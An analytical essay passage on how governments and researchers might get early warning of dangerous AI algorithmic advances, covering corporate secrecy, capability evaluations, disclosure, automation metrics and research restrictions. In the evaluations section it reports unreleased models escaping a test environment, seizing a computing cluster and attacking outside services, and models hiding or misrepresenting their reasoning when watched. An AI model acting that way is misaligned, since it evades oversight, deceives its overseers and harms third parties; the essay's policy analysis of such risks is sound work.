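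Stricter rules sharply reduced the number of flags. Only 56 papers met both the dual-use criteria and the criteria for pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and 13 of those also qualified for operational detail. But the same model made all these judgments from the same abstracts, so its errors are probably correlated.

### Pathogens and algorithms

Dangerous pathogen research is easier to spot in one way, because experts can list what worries them. Science Editor lists yes-or-no questions for reviewers, such as whether an experiment would make a pathogen spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment. The obvious question about an algorithm is whether it would make AI systems more capable, and most machine-learning researchers would say yes about their own papers. The first paper on GRPO described a better way to train a model to do mathematics, and a search for alarming words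 would have found nothing in it.

In other ways, pathogen research is harder to judge than AI research. Scientists who develop vaccines may need to study the same properties that make a virus dangerous. Nobody can ethically test whether an altered virus spreads among people, but a laboratory can run a new algorithm on harmless tasks and measure the gain. The lists also have gaps, since AI-designed proteins may not belong to any listed pathogen.

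Biologists may have more time to respond after publication, because misusing a result takes laboratory skills and materials. A programmer can download an algorithm's code the same day, although only organizations with a lot of computing power can use some methods at full scale. In both fields, journals often check a paper only after it has appeared as a preprint. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* cites an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting, but the checks vary in scope.

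Checklists could still work for some AI research. Researchers who publish a way to break a cipher, get around a model's safety rules or help design toxins usually say so in the abstract, and a checklist could include specific questions about each kind of work. Few such questions exist for a general training method, whose danger depends on what people later train with it.

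## What can a warning system watch besides papers?

A monitor can't flag a paper that nobody publishes. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main findings. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look bad. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the Transformer paper today. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind replied that it still shares much of its research but acknowledged that its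 policy had changed.

AI21 Labs released Jamba less than six months after the Mamba preprint. A company with a six-month embargo on publishing research could therefore build a method into its products before anyone outside the company has read about it.

Companies also have the strongest reason to withhold the methods that matter most. If they keep half of all pivotal methods secret, a detector that catches 90% of the published ones catches only 45% overall. Its precision falls too, because there are half as many pivotal papers to find among nearly as many ordinary ones.

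Other companies besides DeepMind have also become more secretive. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* described companies keeping research private that they might once have shared. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues studied all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. The Chinese news site ScienceNet.cn (2026) reports that more than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

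The study left out Google, which is publicly traded, and the blog posts and technical reports where many AI companies announce their results. It is therefore better evidence of how little start-ups write for journals and conferences than of how much they keep secret. But AI companies have a clear incentive for secrecy. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out that a drug company can patent a discovery and still publish it, while an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance.

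Companies also withhold whole models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use. These sources are anonymous, but public results support the claim that more powerful models exist. For instance, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, a warning system that waits for releases will miss both the new method and the model that uses it.

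### Testing methods in rounds

An independent laboratory could test published methods in rounds and drop the weak ones before the tests become expensive. Suppose it starts with 220 methods, about as many as a very good detector would flag at one NeurIPS. The table assumes GPUs that perform 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Round | Methods | Runs of each | Operations per run | GPU-hours in total |
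|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 3 | 10^18 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 50 | 3 | 10^19 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 10^20 | 8,300 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 10^21 | 8,300 |

The total is about 23,000 GPU-hours, or $68,000 at $3 an hour, not counting the baseline runs or the search for good settings for each method. Labour would cost much more. If an engineer paid $1,000 a day needs three days to get each of the 220 methods working, the first round alone would cost $660,000. AI agents that can write and debug this code would make the scheme much cheaper.

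The laboratory should not choose methods by the size of their gains alone, because a small gain that grows with scale can matter more than a large one that doesn't. Also testing every method at 10^17 operations would add only a tenth to the computing used in the first round, and would give a first indication of which gains are growing. The Transformer would have passed easily, but Chinchilla would probably have failed, because its advantage over the older recipe was small and shrinking at that scale.

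Testers don't need a company's permission for this kind of testing if the code is public, and they can start the day a preprint appears. They can't test methods that stay secret.

### Measuring savings from the outside

A secret method can still leave traces in a finished model. If outsiders know how much computing power a developer used to train a model, they can compare it with an older one that performs equally well. Dividing the computing power used to train the older model by that used for the newer one gives the compute-equivalent gain of everything that changed in between, published or not. For example, DeepSeek reported the cost of V3's final training run, so readers could make this comparison roughly within days.

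The normal rate of progress makes a single advance hard to detect. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At those rates, the requirement falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 in a year. A model that matched the previous year's best with a tenth of the computing power would stand out, but a method that reduced the requirement as much as Chinchilla did, by a factor of about 3.7, would be within the range of ordinary progress.

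A large saving in computing power might also have an ordinary explanation, such as better data or training on the answers of a stronger model. The developers of the leading models usually don't disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. If that estimate is off by a factor of two, the calculated saving will be too.

### Testing finished models

Capability evaluations don't require anyone to judge which method matters. Evaluators give a finished model tasks such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting a virology experiment, and see how well it does. They can detect a dangerous ability even if it comes from a trade secret or from several minor improvements at once.

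However, a model has to exist before anyone can evaluate it, and a test just before release may come too late. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes an incident in July 2026 in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. An evaluation scheduled for the release date would have come after the incident.

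Models may also behave differently when they detect that people are watching. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading account of it.

Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access, and often for permission to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said something similar days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could carry their secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping an evaluator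 from working inside two companies at once.

Both concerns are legitimate, and they conflict most over the facts needed to monitor algorithmic progress. An evaluator might be allowed to report that a model has become much better at designing attacks on software, but not to explain how. Governments could then prepare for that model, but not for other developers who might soon discover the same method.

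### Gains outside the model

Even a thorough evaluation can go out of date without any change to the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get more out of a model after its basic training is finished. Inference gains come from letting the model use more computing power on each task. Systems gains come from additions such as tools, better prompts or software that coordinates several copies of the model. Asset gains come from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or special hardware.

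A small example shows how large an inference gain can be. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software. If the attempts are independent and the user can check each one, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

An evaluator who allowed one attempt would call the model weak at this task, but an attacker who kept trying would find it reliable. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so retrying usually helps less than it would if they were.

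Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 perform about as well as OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini. Their main example of a systems gain is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and was the first such agent to discover an unknown security flaw. They also point to a state-sponsored Chinese group that in 2025 built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

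This creates a problem for rules that rely on testing a model before release. A developer can't try every tool and prompt that outsiders will later invent, and a method that works can spread freely. Inference gains also help smaller models that anyone can download and modify catch up with stronger models that companies keep behind safeguards. Goemans and colleagues therefore want evaluators to ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. They also suggest monitoring models after release and regulating the companies, cloud services and agent systems involved.

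Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how governments regulate models. But these proposals would add to rules for models rather than replace them, and the team accepts that the base model may remain the main limit on performance.

Anyone monitoring papers should take seriously any gains that don't require a new model, because they can arrive faster than other advances. A better way of prompting works on existing models the day it is published, whereas a new architecture can't be used until somebody trains a model with it. Testing a prompting method is also inexpensive, since the laboratory doesn't have to train anything. Whenever such a technique looks promising, someone should repeat the old dangerous-capability tests with it.

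### Warnings from inside the companies

Employees can know about an advance months before anyone else, and their companies can warn the government, as two did in 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it about what to disclose. The weaknesses do not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

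Jim VandeHei of Axios reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December, earlier than the companies had expected.

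Someone who watched only publications would have learned of these cryptography flaws months after the government did, and still would not know how they work. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

This case is encouraging but unusually easy. Any researcher who finds a way to weaken internet encryption knows the finding is dangerous, and the companies rely on that encryption themselves. A researcher who finds a more efficient training method may see nothing to report, and the company has a commercial reason to keep it secret.

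VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Because this screening is secret, outsiders can't tell how many dangers it catches or how many harmless models it delays.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

A warning system can also watch for conditions that would speed up advances. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures of how far AI systems have taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it. Companies could, for example, record how researchers spend their time, which decisions they leave to AI, what permissions AI systems have and how often the systems try to subvert their instructions. Outsiders can use public sources to estimate a few of the measures, such as the number of researchers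 and how companies divide their computing power between uses.

One measure is capital's share of research spending. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers, the share is 80%. A rise to 95% could mean AI systems are doing work people used to do. It could also mean that chips have become more expensive or that the company has started a very large training run. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure is reliable and recommend using several together. They also suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a sudden change at one company.

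The existing evidence is hard to interpret. IFP cites an open-ended safety research problem on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, used a simple model to forecast that more than 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. But it is less clear that partial automation has made AI capabilities grow faster. Anthropic's own tests show faster growth since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

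More data may not settle the disagreement about how much automation would speed up progress. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject in 2025 and published the findings as *When AI Builds AI*. The participants disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions, and each side could fit much of the same evidence into its own view.

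These measures could show that a company is becoming able to produce and test many more ideas, though they would not identify a pivotal method. Such an increase would be a good reason to expect surprises and to run other checks more often.

| What to watch | What it can detect | How early | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of published methods | Whether a gain is real, and whether it grows over the range tested | Days to months after the preprint | Nobody, if the code is public |
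| Compute-equivalent gains of new models | Unusually fast progress, including progress from secret methods | After release | Developers, who know how much computing power they used |
| Capability evaluations | Dangerous abilities, whatever produced them | After training, and before release if the developer allows it | Developers |
| Company disclosure | Unpublished methods and findings | Possibly within days of the discovery | Developers, and staff who see the danger |
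| Automation measures | Conditions for faster progress | Possibly before the advances themselves | Developers, for most of the data |

### Panels that can judge quickly

A prepared group can quickly work out what a warning means, as cryptographers showed in November 2026. On 16 November, Anthropic gave several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) its new results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several standards meant to withstand quantum computers. These results are separate from the weaknesses in the joint statement, but according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), they also came from unreleased Claude models. The group had only recently formed and has 21 experts, according to *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (Newsroom America, 2026). It published a verdict on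 30 November, the day Anthropic released the papers.

Lattice cryptography hides secrets in high-dimensional grids, which are easy to navigate with the right key and extremely hard to navigate without it. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on grids with a certain regular structure. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the experts describe how its running time grows. If the number of structured components is fixed and each has size n, the number of steps is about

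n^(c log n)

where c is a constant. This grows much more slowly than an exponential. With c set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81. An attack that also started at 2^64 but grew exponentially with n would need 2^128.

CIRG explained why this growth rate doesn't put the standards in trouble, at least for now. The rate leaves out an enormous amount of computation that the real attack needs, so even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The more secure versions also add components while keeping n at 256, so the slow growth in n doesn't directly help an attacker. The experts still expect improvements to the attack soon, and can't yet say whether these will threaten practical systems.

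CIRG told organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level their systems can support, and make it easy to switch schemes. It also asked AI companies to report which systems they had attacked without success and how much effort they had spent. A successful attack is much easier to interpret if we know how many others failed.

A panel on AI methods would have a harder job than the cryptographers did. They had a precise mathematical result, and they didn't have to search for it because Anthropic brought it to them. To judge a new training method, a panel would need the code, computing power and permission to test at scale, and its members might still disagree about what the method will lead to. But a group that already exists, has its members' trust and can receive secrets would at least not lose weeks getting organized.

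The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, with up to 60 members under the implementing rules. The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand information from the developer and evaluate the model.

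These powers let the panel act on its suspicions, which CIRG cannot do. However, the alerts concern models rather than research, so a paper describing a dangerous method would not qualify until the panel could connect the method to a particular model. By then, the model's developer may have been using the method for some time.

### Restricting research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants to prevent dangerous AI research. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

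The research ban exists because algorithmic progress would undermine the limits on training. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. If someone discovers a method with a compute-equivalent gain of ten, a run just below the limit can match an older run at about 10^25. Governments could lower the limit after each such discovery, but only if they knew about it.

To enforce the ban, someone would have to recognize dangerous research, preferably before anyone has done it. The agreement could avoid judging individual papers by banning broad categories, such as all work on more efficient training. That would stop far more ordinary research than pivotal research, including some that would be useful for safety. MIRI's case is strongest if one accepts its view of the danger, because the danger would then outweigh the loss of even a great many papers.

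Verification is also difficult. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but a few researchers can develop a good idea with very little equipment. MIRI proposes legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification, but concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

### Pacing automated research

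In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a less drastic request, asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP reads their letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option to pace it is a good response. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but considers the other two claims much less certain. It also complains that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

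IFP proposes a conditional version, in which experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that research and into safety work, defences or new uses of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. People who think the thresholds are far away could support the plan without giving up much, since they would expect it to apply rarely.

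A threshold on automated research doesn't require anyone to identify a pivotal paper, which is an advantage over a research ban. But it does require good measurements, and the companies own most of the data. That is why many of the think tank's 23 recommendations are about information. They include laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's AI testing centre), and technology to verify what data centres are doing.

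The main weakness of a threshold is the time it takes to agree on one. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If agreement takes a year, that length will have more than tripled before the rule takes effect. A threshold based on current systems would need a large margin, which would make the rule look premature to the people who have to approve it.

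### Publishing openly and preparing defences

Others think secrecy is the greater danger. When DeepMind's restrictions became known, the chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai warned that they would stifle innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). This is not a neutral opinion, since start-ups benefit when richer companies give their research away. But openness also lets outsiders check claims. Independent researchers showed in less than three months that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks had received too much credit, and they could do so only because the method was public. Ioannidis asks how anyone can know whether a company's claims are true and reproducible if it never publishes.

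The computer scientist Emma Pierson, quoted by ScienceNet.cn, thinks that both open and secret AI research could speed up the development of harmful models. Publishing a method helps every developer, but keeping it secret may give one company a lead that nobody else can assess. Researchers can also disclose their work selectively, for instance by publishing the size of a gain and the tests that support it while giving the full method only to an independent laboratory.

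Societal resilience, which means making society harder to harm, relies least on recognizing particular advances. An organization that has replaced its encryption to remove the newly discovered weaknesses is safer whether the attacker is an AI company, a foreign government or a criminal with a leaked method. IFP recommends investing in cybersecurity and biosecurity partly because doing so would be worthwhile even if automated research proved less dangerous than feared. Goemans and colleagues also see resilience as a necessary addition to rules for AI companies.

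Early warning still helps here, because defences take time to build. Anthropic and OpenAI are replacing their own vulnerable encryption several years earlier than planned, and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. They had known about the problem for months and have some of the world's best engineers. A hospital or a water company that first heard of it in December will probably need longer.
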